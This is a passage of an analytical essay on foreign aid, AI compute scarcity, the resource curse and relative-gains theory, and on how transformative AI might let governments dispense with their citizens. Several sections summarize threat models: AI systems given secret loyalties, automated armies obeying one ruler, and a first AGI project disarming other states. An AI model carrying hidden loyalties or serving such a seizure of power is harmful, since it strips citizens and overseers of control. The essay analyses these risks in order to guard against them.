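President George W. Bush launched the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR) in 2003 to pay for HIV prevention, testing and treatment, mostly in Africa. Congress has appropriated more than $130 billion for it, according to *The U.S. President’s Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR)*, a fact sheet from the health policy research organization KFF. Annual funding rose from $1.9 billion in 2004 to $6 billion in 2026, or about $18 per American.

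The program estimates that it has saved 26 million lives, at a cost of $5,000 per life. This estimate depends on assumptions about what would have happened without the program, but local records also suggest a large effect. Brookings' *The new "America First Global Health Strategy" could erode years of progress* (2026) cites research from Rakai, Uganda, where the share of children who were orphans fell from 21.5% in 2003–2004 to 6.3% by 2020–2022. Researchers associate this decline with PEPFAR-funded treatment.

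Religious conservatives were an important part of Bush's winning coalition, and some of their leaders had taken up AIDS in Africa as a moral cause. The evangelist Franklin Graham held a conference on AIDS in Washington in 2002, where Senator Jesse Helms, a longtime opponent of foreign aid, said he was ashamed of having done so little. AIDS activists and Black members of Congress had been pressing for action for years. The 2003 law gave religious groups some of what they wanted by reserving a third of prevention money for programs promoting abstinence until marriage and letting faith-based organizations decline to provide services they objected to, such as condoms.

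Food aid survived because American farmers and shipping companies earned money from it. PEPFAR had contractors too, and Brookings notes that it relied heavily on charities and US consulting firms. But from 2004 American regulators approved cheap generic HIV drugs for the program, many from Indian companies, even where patents kept them off the US market. American drug companies would have preferred PEPFAR to buy their branded drugs. Commercial interest therefore explains much less of PEPFAR than of food aid, and moral concern probably explains more.

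PEPFAR was also useful to the United States. In 2025 Republican senator Bill Cassidy called it "the epitome of soft power" in a post quoted by EPPC's *PEPFAR Funding Problems Persist Despite Rubio’s Waivers*. However, goodwill is a vague return on $130 billion. If the US government had mainly wanted votes or military bases, it could have offered the money to countries that had less HIV but could give more in return.

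### How PEPFAR's supporters lost control

The coalition began to split before Trump returned to office. In 2023 some opponents of abortion claimed that PEPFAR money was reaching organizations that promoted abortion. Congress had previously renewed the program for five years at a time, but in March 2024 it renewed it for only one. PEPFAR continued after that renewal lapsed because most of its legal basis is permanent.

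On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered a 90-day freeze on foreign aid, and four days later Secretary of State Marco Rubio ordered a stop to work on existing projects. After a public outcry, Rubio exempted life-saving HIV services, but many clinics still could not get money or drugs. The Bush Center described a Christian maternity clinic in Côte d'Ivoire that had permission to operate but no access to the supply network for its medicines. In February the administration canceled about 90% of the funding that went through USAID, which handled nearly 60% of PEPFAR's direct assistance to other countries.

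Congress did not vote for these cuts. Brookings reports that spending on HIV fell by 34% in the 2025 fiscal year, while appropriations were only about 4% below their 2024 level. Congress also defeated an attempt to take back $400 million in 2025, according to the campaign group Health GAP's *Deadly Slowdown* (2026). For 2026, it provided $4.7 billion for PEPFAR's direct programs, compared with the $2.9 billion the administration requested. But officials who answered to the president decided whether to pay out the money Congress approved.

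The simplest explanation for why religious voters did not stop Trump is that they cared about PEPFAR but cared more about other things he offered, such as conservative judges and limits on abortion. A leader can neglect a policy his supporters like if it isn't the reason they support him. Religious voters were also less able to punish Trump because he could not run for president again. Some religious groups kept campaigning. The Maryknoll Office for Global Concerns (2026), a Catholic organization, warned in May that PEPFAR's funding could be "choked off".

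The administration is replacing the old program with agreements negotiated with individual governments, under a strategy meant to make America "safer, stronger, and more prosperous". More than 30 governments had signed by August 2026, and they face an average cut in American support of 58% from 2024 levels, according to the Center for Global Development's *Where the Trump Administration’s Global Health Agreements Stand* (2026). Each government promises to spend more of its own money as that support declines. A good argument for this is that PEPFAR had long left governments dependent on services that outsiders ran.

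But the terms are hard to explain by need or ability to pay. Nigeria must contribute nearly $3 billion, about 60% of the total cost, to receive $2 billion. El Salvador, which has nearly four times Nigeria's income per person and a third of its HIV prevalence, must pay only 38%. Brookings also reports that the United States asked Zambia for 25 years of health data in exchange for five years of aid, and has held up an agreement with Zambia over access to minerals. The United States first gave HIV aid without requiring anything specific in return, but its aid now looks more like the trade in concessions that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe.

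The aid cuts have had serious but uneven effects. International HIV assistance fell by 18% in 2025, though 32.1 million people were still receiving treatment, according to *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026), the annual report of UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS agency. Euronews' *Aid cuts leave 446,000 fewer people on HIV prevention drugs, UN warns* (2026) reports the damage to prevention. Trump administration officials argue that PEPFAR is still curbing the epidemic and have released new patient data to support this, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pushes back on claims that cuts to global HIV program* (2026). Both sides could be right for now, because people who miss a test or a preventive drug may not need treatment until years later.

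HIV drugs work only while patients keep taking them, so even after 20 years of aid, recipients still depended on the next delivery. Metered access to an AI would create the same dependence. Clinics, trained staff and laboratories last longer, and the countries that used aid money to build them are best placed to cope if deliveries stop.

### Whether AI would be scarce

A government can copy a model's weights for almost nothing, and it keeps its own copy when it gives one away. But running the model takes computers, and while those are scarce, serving foreign requests displaces domestic ones. The government then has to choose between supplying other countries and supplying its own people, as India did with vaccines in March 2021.

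The shortage would vary by the hour. Suppose the holder's data centers can serve 10 million people at once, and 12 million at home want to use them in the afternoon but only 3 million at night. There is no room for foreign users in the afternoon unless citizens wait, but there is room for 7 million at night. Unlike a vaccine, an hour of computing can't be stored, so the holder gives up very little by offering the spare capacity to countries where it is daytime. Those countries would get a useful service, but they might lose it whenever demand in the holder's country jumped. COVAX had similar trouble with surplus doses from other countries. Watson and colleagues mention unpredictable deliveries and doses that were about to expire.

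Vaccine shortages ended partly because people need only a few doses. Demand for a transformative AI may have no such limit. If it can do profitable research, the country that controls it could always find work for more chips, and its leaders might never feel they had enough. This is a reason to expect longer delays in sharing AI than in sharing vaccines. But the computing needed for a given task tends to fall quickly, so the country could cheaply offer foreigners last year's model and keep the newest for itself. The older model might diagnose malaria nearly as well but be much less useful to a country trying to compete in research.

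The closest equivalent to an AI's weights is a vaccine's recipe, meaning its patents and the knowledge of how to manufacture it. In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents on COVID-19 products. The EU and several other rich governments resisted. The United States supported a waiver for vaccines in May 2021, and members agreed on a much narrower version in June 2022, when doses were no longer scarce. Opponents argued that new factories would lack the necessary skills and compete for scarce ingredients. A country that received an AI's weights would likewise need engineers and chips.

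Even so, sharing the recipe would not have taken finished doses from anyone, yet governments that eventually gave away hundreds of millions of doses resisted it. They wanted to protect their drug companies' profits and, they said, the incentive to develop new medicines. A government that refused to share an AI's weights could not blame a shortage either, because weights can be copied. It might want to protect its companies or fear what the recipient would do with the model.

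## When a state no longer depends on its people's work and taxes

The governments that vaccinated their own citizens first needed them to reopen factories, staff hospitals and pay taxes. Even a ruler who did not care about public opinion would have had a reason to vaccinate the workforce. A transformative AI could remove that reason by doing the work itself. Several writers on AI argue that citizens would then lose much of their bargaining power with their governments.

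### The argument and its premises

The argument's premise is that rulers share wealth and power partly because they need people to cooperate. Workers produce what the government taxes, most taxpayers pay without resisting, and soldiers and police carry out orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

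The next premise is that a transformative AI could supply the labor, revenue and force a government needs. If it did, people could no longer put much pressure on the government by refusing to cooperate. Suppose a government collects 90 units of tax from workers and 10 from AI companies. A general strike could cost it 90% of its income, so it has to negotiate. If the AI companies later pay 990 units and the workers still pay 90, the same strike would cost it about 8%, so the workers would have lost most of their leverage even though they are no poorer.

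The government would also have less reason to invest in people. If educating a child costs 100 units and raises the child's future taxes by 120, the government gains 20. If AI reduces the extra tax to 40, the government loses 60 on every child. It might still keep the schools open because parents want them and can vote.

The argument therefore depends on how much of what citizens now receive comes from their economic value. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives two reasons why powerful organizations look after ordinary people. People bring in money, and they can affect who stays in power by voting or threatening to revolt. AI could remove the first reason by being cheaper than human workers, but the second would remain unless votes and revolts also became ineffective.

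### Three accounts of how it could happen

Drago and Laine think the main cause would be a change in where governments get their money. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff, then to replace employees at higher and higher levels. Governments would then depend on taxing AI companies instead of wages. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD member's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest watching for other countries' revenues to start resembling those of oil states. Writing in April 2025, they thought AI that could do most valuable work might be only a few years away, but they believed governments and developers could still prevent the outcome they feared.

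Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens could lose power even if nobody intends it and AI improves only gradually. A government may automate its tax office, courts and police to reduce corruption and improve services, and because it fears falling behind other countries. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and interpret existing ones. Companies and culture also come to rely more on AI, and each change makes the others harder to resist. Eventually politicians may lose control as well, and the government would no longer really be in charge of the AI.

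*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how people could use AI to seize power on purpose, possibly very quickly. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only one person. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that the army later adopts. Or a few people could have sole use of an AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. Past coup leaders needed many people to join in or at least stand aside, and these methods would greatly reduce that number.

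These accounts differ on whether people must lose their economic importance before they lose political power. A president with an obedient automated army could end elections while most people still had jobs and paid taxes. Giving every citizen shares in AI companies would not stop that president, though it might reduce the danger that Drago and Laine describe. Checking military AI for secret loyalties might stop the president, but it would find nothing wrong if a country automated its civil service openly and legally.

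### What oil income does to a government

Oil states offer a partial test of the argument. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government relies largely on income such as oil money rather than taxes on its people's work. The "resource curse" is their term for the harm that such wealth may do to a country.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He measured reliance on oil as fuel exports divided by GDP, and tested whether it predicted a country's democracy score, from 0 to 10, five years later. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the country's earlier score. Reliance on oil at the level of Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lowered the score by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. This fits the theory, since farming employs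 many people and brings governments little non-tax income.

Oil seemed to harm democracy most in poor countries. In Ross's model, a new field that exported $10 billion of oil a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. He proposed three explanations for the link between oil and autocracy. Low taxes and generous spending could weaken people's demand for a say in government, oil money could pay for repression, and growth from oil might not bring the social changes that usually help democracy.

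Comparisons between countries can mislead, because Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in much besides oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) therefore used statistical models to compare each country with its own past, with data from 1800 to 2006. They found no sign that oil made countries less democratic. They concluded that 45 of 53 countries that relied on natural resources had either benefited politically or shown no effect. Ross similarly mentioned in a footnote to his article that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he controlled for the fixed differences between countries.

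Andersen and Ross reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the years before the late 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with it. The count of 53 countries also lacked a comparison group, so it didn't show that oil states had become only slightly more democratic over time while other states had made much more progress.

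Andersen and Ross argue that oil began to protect autocrats because the profits started to reach them. Foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments across the developing world took over those companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms.

If this is right, a government would have to collect the AI industry's profits to become independent of its people, however large the industry was. A government that controlled who used an AI but left the profits with the developers would still need other taxpayers. It might also come to depend on the developers, who could then demand favors that voters would dislike.

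Ross's review *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015) cites a meta-analysis of 29 studies that found oil had a negative effect on democracy. Most of the research he reviews suggests that oil helps autocracies survive. The evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies is mixed, and some studies found that it made democracies more stable. This suggests that an AI windfall would be more likely to keep the Chinese Communist Party in power than to end elections in the United States.

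Ross both made the original claim and reviewed it, and other specialists are less convinced. Brooks and Kurtz (2022), in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, call the question "still unresolved" after two decades of research. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point to large differences between regions and to substantial evidence against a political curse.

Latin America is the main exception. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, which draws on work by the political scientist Thad Dunning, the region's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbors. Dunning argues that this is because the rich have less to fear from democracy when oil, rather than their own property, pays for what voters want. Wealthy people might likewise accept elections more readily if AI profits could pay for public services without higher taxes on their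 land and savings.

Another test of the theory is what happens when oil production declines. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examined 36 countries whose production had fallen for at least ten years after a peak. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Because democracy was spreading in many places anyway, the change relative to the general trend among these countries is a better measure. That change was about 9 percentage points after 15 years. Government revenue fell after the peak, while protests for democracy increased and elections became more competitive. Something else that happened around the time of the peaks might explain these changes, but the timing fits the idea that rulers concede more when they need their people again.

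AI is unlikely to give citizens that second chance. Oil-producing states know that their wells will run dry or their customers will switch to other fuels, and Saudi Arabia is already trying to develop other industries. Drago and Laine point out that AI does not run out and keeps improving, so a government funded by it would have much less reason to prepare to need workers again.

Oil states are also a limited test because they still need people. They employ citizens or foreigners as engineers, clerks, police officers and soldiers, who can strike or refuse orders. The evidence from oil is mostly about what happens when a government needs fewer taxpayers. A government that needed none of these workers either would be in a position no oil state has been in.

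### Norway, Alaska and Oman

When Norway discovered oil in the late 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. It now saves its oil income in a national fund that Drago and Laine valued at over $1.7 trillion in 2025, or more than $300,000 per person. By convention, the government withdraws only about as much each year as it expects the fund to earn, and parliament allocates that money through the regular budget rather than sending checks to citizens.

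The usual explanation for Norway's success is that it had democratic institutions before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. But Norway was also already prosperous, and its government continued to depend on its people's work and taxes. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry, and they pay some of the highest taxes in the world. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can manage a windfall well, which is easier than remaining a democracy after its citizens' work has lost its economic value.

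Alaska is a closer model for an AI dividend. Its voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of the state's oil revenue, and since 1982 the state has paid almost every resident an equal share of the proceeds each year. It also abolished its personal income tax in 1980. When oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut the 2016 dividend from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017, ruling that the dividend had to compete for money in the annual budget like any other program.

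Mike Dunleavy then won the governorship in 2018 by promising to restore full payments, but the legislature would not fund them every year. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, when the formula still in state law would have produced well over $3,000. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, which bought about three times as much then as it did in 2025.

Alaskans had votes, independent courts and a popular program that paid them directly, and still lost much of their dividend money. Legislators needed it for schools and other services, not to enrich a ruler's friends, and many voters preferred a smaller dividend to a new income tax. Encouragingly, no politician has managed to abolish the dividend. But the case shows that people who receive a share of AI profits under an ordinary law could not count on how much they would get.

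Autocracies also differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote research by Eibl and Hertog comparing Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and each had one ruler for decades afterwards. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the oil money, infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, lists Oman among rentier states where most citizens live in abject poverty, but that is hard to reconcile with Oman's child mortality figures.

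Oman had no strong democratic institutions before its oil wealth, so they cannot explain its welfare state. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers buy off the population when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did when he came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would protect people from a ruler with advanced AI, who could detect a revolt early and put it down with machines. If they are right, AI would remove the threat that made Oman more generous than Equatorial Guinea.

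### AI against a government's own citizens

Repression has always taken a lot of labor. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees and even more informants to watch 16 million people. It still could not read every letter or listen to every call. An AI could read all of a country's messages, connect them with payments and camera footage, and pick out the people most likely to organize a protest. The police could then visit a few hundred organizers before the protest began.

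The best evidence that governments already use AI to suppress protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) matched records of local unrest with government purchases of facial-recognition systems. Local authorities bought more of this technology after unrest, and places that had bought more went on to have fewer protests under conditions that usually lead to them. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new products, including some for private customers. Repression may therefore help an autocracy's AI industry.

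Even with surveillance, a government needs people to carry out arrests. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German forces waiting for them did not shoot. The regime lost control of the country within weeks. According to Kulveit and colleagues, dependence on soldiers and police restrains a government in two ways. It cannot badly mistreat the groups from which it recruits its soldiers, and soldiers and police can refuse particular orders.

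Some rulers already try to escape these restraints by hiring outsiders. Bahrain has long recruited Sunni Muslims from countries such as Pakistan and Jordan into its security forces, which it used against a mostly Shia protest movement in 2011. Foreign recruits have few relatives among the protesters, but they can still go home, demand more money or change sides. Automated forces might do none of these things, though they might refuse illegal orders if their developers had trained them to.

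That possibility makes the training of government AI a constitutional question. But as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed, a company that refuses a government's demands can lose its business, so the refusal protects citizens only while the government has no good substitute. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments and developers agree on rules against using AI to seize power, build those rules into the systems, and let outsiders check the systems for secret loyalties.

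### How long elections, courts and officials could hold out

In a democracy, people can have political power even if they produce little economic value. Pensioners do not serve in the army and mostly do not work, yet the largest program in the US federal budget is Social Security, which mainly pays pensions. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and politicians are afraid of losing their votes. A whole population living on AI profits could use its votes in the same way.

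The comparison with pensioners is imperfect because they have allies who work. Younger people pay for pensions partly because they expect to receive them, and many pensioners earned their claims by paying in. If nobody worked, voters would face a government that controlled almost all the income and machines, and their votes would count only if officials obeyed the result.

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on the night of December 3, 2024, and sent soldiers to the parliament. Members got inside and voted within hours to end it. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the members out, which the soldiers never did. Yoon lifted martial law, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. South Korean democracy survived because voters had elected an independent parliament, judges were willing to rule against a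 president, and soldiers hesitated. An automated force might not have hesitated, and could have cleared the parliament before the vote.

Laws and habits could protect citizens for some time after their work had lost its value, but that protection depends on people holding particular jobs. Keeping humans in command of the army, the police and the courts might protect citizens better than keeping humans in factories. Human command would make those services slower or more expensive, and governments that feared a foreign rival would be under pressure to give it up.

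Drago and Laine accept that institutions and culture change slowly, but they think incentives eventually override them. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that nearly all farming societies became rigid hierarchies because farming rewarded that arrangement, and that industry later rewarded freer societies. Those changes took generations or longer. If institutions resist for even 50 years, citizens have time to secure property and legal rights, though AI could speed up the change.

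People's loss of bargaining power over the state is a reason to settle their claims early, while they can still strike and withhold taxes. *Position* urges governments to tax AI before they lose their reason to look after citizens. Alaska's experience suggests that the legal form of these claims would matter. A constitutional right to a payment, or shares that citizens own, would be harder to cut than a payment set in the annual budget. But a government able to ignore its constitution could also ignore these protections.

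Competition between states might also discourage governments from sharing the wealth AI creates. Drago and Laine warn that a government paying its people a basic income out of AI taxes could fall behind one that did not. How far it would fall behind depends on how rich AI makes the country. If output rose tenfold, giving everyone today's average income would take a tenth of the new output. A government with a large lead could easily afford that, but one in a close race might prefer to spend the money on more computers.

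### Fewer supporters at home and fewer advocates for foreigners

In selectorate theory's terms, the winning coalition would shrink. A leader who no longer needed workers, taxpayers or soldiers might have to satisfy only the people who ran the AI, its data centers and its chip supply. These people would be well paid at first. But if an AI could learn their jobs, the leader could replace them one by one, and they too would lose their bargaining power.

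Ordinary citizens might still live better than they do now. An AI doctor for everyone would cost the leader very little, and a comfortable population is easier to govern. But citizens would depend on the leader's goodwill and would have no good way to object if the service got worse or came with conditions. They would be in a similar position to a country whose access to a foreign AI can be revoked.

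Foreigners would also be worse off if citizens lost influence over their government. The evangelicals who backed HIV treatment in Africa and the farmers who saved food aid succeeded because politicians needed their votes, money or cooperation. A government that no longer needed its citizens would have little reason to listen when they spoke up for foreigners.

People in poor countries would also lose income from their work. Workers who move to rich countries send home far more money than governments give in aid, but Drago and Laine expect rich countries to admit fewer immigrants once they no longer need their labor. They also think governments would find it hard to extend a basic income to non-citizens. In their view, the result could resemble a caste system in which a person's prospects depend on their country of birth.

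Foreign governments might keep more influence over a state with transformative AI than its own public would. Even if the state's ruler had nothing to fear at home, a country that made essential chipmaking machines could stop supplying them, and a country with nuclear weapons could threaten retaliation.

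## National interest and the fear of strengthening others

A government that no longer feared its own citizens would still face other armed states, and anything it gave them might one day help them threaten or fight it. That worry can stop a deal that would make both sides richer. Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about how often this happens.

### Absolute and relative gains

A state's absolute gain from a deal is what the deal adds to its own wealth or security. Its relative gain is how much more or less it gains than another state does from the same deal. If Americans earn $10 billion by selling AI services to China, and Chinese companies earn $14 billion by using them, the United States gains $10 billion in absolute terms but loses $4 billion relative to China.

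In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco put the worry into a formula:

U = G − k(P − G)

The value of a deal to a state is U = G − k(P − G), where G is the state's own gain, P is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds the partner gaining more. Suppose the state gains 10 and its partner gains 14, a gap of 4. If k is 0.5, the deal is worth 10 − 2 = 8, and the state accepts it. If k is 3, the deal is worth 10 − 12 = −2, and the state refuses it even though the deal would make it richer. The state is indifferent when k is 2.5. Grieco expected k to be higher between rivals than between old allies, but never zero, because an ally can become an enemy.

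The formula also gives the loss a state would accept to hold a rival back. Suppose an export ban makes the state lose 1 unit and the rival lose 2. The state gains 1 unit relative to its rival, so the ban is worth −1 + k to it, and any state with a k above 1 will impose the ban. The formula treats pulling ahead and not falling behind alike, although Grieco thought that states mainly feared falling behind and did not mean that they would accept losses to pull ahead.

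A partner can sometimes remove the obstacle by paying the state. If it hands over 2 of its 14 units, each side has 12, and the deal is worth 12 to the state whatever k is. A government with a transformative AI could likewise charge more for access. But a payment compensates poorly if the partner learns something that keeps adding to its strength, such as how to design its own weapons.

Grieco's critics accepted that states sometimes reason like this, but thought he had exaggerated how much it matters. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) argued that relative gains are a serious obstacle to cooperation between two states and a much smaller one among many. Suppose ten states regard one another as possible rivals, and two of them make the deal that brings 10 to one and 14 to the other. The first falls 4 behind one rival but moves 10 ahead of the other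 eight. If it refuses the deal, another state may take its place, and the first will then be behind both.

How reassuring this is depends on how many states could build a transformative AI. If only the United States and China could, each would have a single rival to compare itself with, and Snidal agreed with Grieco about that case. But neither would have much reason to worry about what Kenya gained from an AI tutor.

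In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) traced the fear of strengthening others to the circumstances states face. The states in his model care only about their own wealth, but one may later attack another. If war costs little, a state that gains more from a deal can use its extra strength to conquer its partner, so the partner refuses. The partner can safely accept if war would cost more than conquest could bring.

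Nuclear weapons make war between great powers ruinous, so by Powell's reasoning these powers should be able to tolerate one another's gains. But if a transformative AI could locate submarines and intercept missiles, its owner might be able to win a war with acceptable losses, and other states would have good reason to fear any deal that helped that owner.

Grieco replied to Snidal and Powell in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). He objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the problem. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons for states to worry about a partner gaining more. A richer partner might, for example, drive harder bargains without threatening war.

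Gowa and Mansfield (1993) applied this to alliances in *Power Politics and International Trade*. Trade makes a partner richer, and a richer partner can afford a stronger army, which is a danger if the partner is a rival but a benefit if it is an ally. In the formula, k could therefore be negative for an ally. If k were −0.5, the deal that brings 10 and 14 would be worth 12 to the state. Using data from 80 years beginning in 1905, they found that allies traded substantially more with each other, especially when two great powers dominated the world.

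### Uses of a transformative AI abroad

The most obvious use of a transformative AI against other states is military. It could choose targets, design weapons and break into networks. Military strength matters only relative to that of other states, so this use gives a government its strongest reason to keep the AI to itself.

A government that mainly wanted faster growth would share the AI with other countries, including rivals, because foreign customers would bring in money and foreign mines and factories would give the AI more to work with. Keeping the AI from a rival gives up some of that income, which is worthwhile only if the government cares enough about its power relative to the rival's.

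A government could also use access to its AI as leverage. But a threat to cut off a customer works only if the government is willing to keep supplying a customer that complies, so bargaining conflicts with denial. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) argue that export controls stop serving their military purpose once a government begins to trade them away, as the Trump administration reportedly did in 2025 when it let China buy a restricted chip in return for easier access to minerals.

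### The first holder as a world government

All of this assumes that other states can still compete. They could not if one state gained a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term, described as an advantage sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". A government that expected to gain such an advantage would have little need to bargain, and rivals that expected this would have strong reason to stop it.

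*AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from the research organization Forethought, describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can) might become a de facto world government. The project's leaders have to decide whom the AI will obey, and the obvious choice is themselves. If the AI then rapidly improves its successors (an intelligence explosion), the project could soon have systems far beyond human ability. These might automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a similar AI. The project could still choose to give power back, for example by publishing the AI's weights, but nobody could force it to.

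The argument fails if the AI does not reliably obey its owners, since they would control very little. It also fails if AI improves slowly or soon stops improving, because other states would have time to catch up, or if it depends on many outsiders, because other states would have something to withhold. Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely but does not know how fast, lasting or concentrated it would be. A large lead is not necessarily decisive, as the United States found when it alone had nuclear weapons.

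A government can seize an AI company that is becoming too powerful, but no higher authority can seize a government's own project. To restrain one, other states would have to threaten war or cut off a supply or network that it depends on and one of them controls, such as Dutch exports of ASML's chipmaking machines. Forethought notes that other states might use such threats to obtain the AI's weights. The threats would be less effective against a joint project of several governments, which would have more combined military power and might control the whole chip supply chain.

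A threat of war looks disproportionate before the AI exists, and it may no longer work once the AI has pulled far ahead. A state that believed this argument might therefore act early, by stealing the weights, attacking data centers or neglecting safety to catch up. For this reason, Forethought recommends that countries outside the project receive major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. A selfish government would have this motive to share only while its rivals could still harm it.

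### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country might also gain a decisive strategic advantage without threatening anyone, by becoming much richer than the others. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Economies have recently grown at a roughly steady rate, so a country eight times as rich as another stays eight times as rich if both grow equally fast. AI could change this if countries spent their output on more AI workers, which produced more output to spend on still more workers. Growth would then speed up as the economy became larger.

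Davidson represents this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − cY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the time in years and c determines how fast output grows. Suppose c is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. The larger country grows by 2% a year at first and the smaller one by 1%.

| Year | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Larger country's share |
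|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 45 | 20 | 1.8 | 92% |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 98% |

The equation gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, which is impossible, so it can apply only until growth reaches physical limits. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the others, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about 25% of the world's output. If all other countries had the same AI and traded among themselves, their bloc would start with 75% and outgrow the United States. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest on its own. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could give a country that share. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution,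 and a comparable rise would bring the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

No country makes everything it needs, so leaving world trade would be expensive. For example, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. But Davidson argues that a country with most of the world's output could survive even if leaving cut every country's output by two-thirds, because it would still be ahead. It could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to leave in order to negotiate terms that kept its lead.

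The objection he takes most seriously is that other countries can copy the leader's technology. The leader has to invent each technology, while followers can take apart its robots, hire its engineers or train their own models on its AI's answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly on training methods that American companies had developed. The leader's own companies would also spread the technology. An American AI could teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and both the robots and the factories would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales by American companies, which would make Americans poorer but increase their share of world output.

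In Grieco's terms, that is how a government with a high k behaves. Davidson doubts that a democracy would do this to friendly countries, but a small group that had seized power might. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their controls on AI chips until they had left authoritarian states behind. The allies might then worry about which of them would be next. If 51 equal members of a group of 100 can outgrow the other 49, 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or a binding agreement might prevent this.

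A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought that Davidson had overestimated how much other countries could copy the leader. The commenter argued that once AIs do all the research, no human employee knows the secrets, so a foreign government has nobody to bribe or hire. Even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, might then outgrow everyone, as long as the others did not attack it or cut off its trade. Such secrecy is plausible for software, but a foreign buyer could still dismantle a robot to copy it. A temporary lead might also become permanent if the leading country used it to claim most of the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth.

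### Britain's ban on exporting machines

States have often tried to keep technology from their rivals. Britain, the first industrial country, did so for well over a century. According to *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973), British lawmakers passed ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the export of machines and the emigration of the artisans who understood them. Under an Irish law of 1785, anyone who enticed a textile worker abroad faced a £500 fine and a year in prison.

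A machine was of little use without someone who understood it. A spinning mule, a machine for making fine thread, reached Philadelphia in 1783, but the mechanic who tried to assemble it there failed. Samuel Slater, who carried his knowledge in his head, decided to leave Derbyshire for America after reading that Pennsylvania had rewarded a builder of textile machinery. By the end of 1790 he was spinning cotton by water power in Rhode Island, using a type of machine that Richard Arkwright had patented in England 21 years earlier. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, obtained the design of the power loom during a visit there in 1810–1811.

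The laws may have caused part of that 21-year delay, but the Americans had also fought a war and had few skilled mechanics. Jeremy's study of Philadelphia attributes the timing to markets and technical obstacles as well as to deliberate efforts to help or hinder the transfer.

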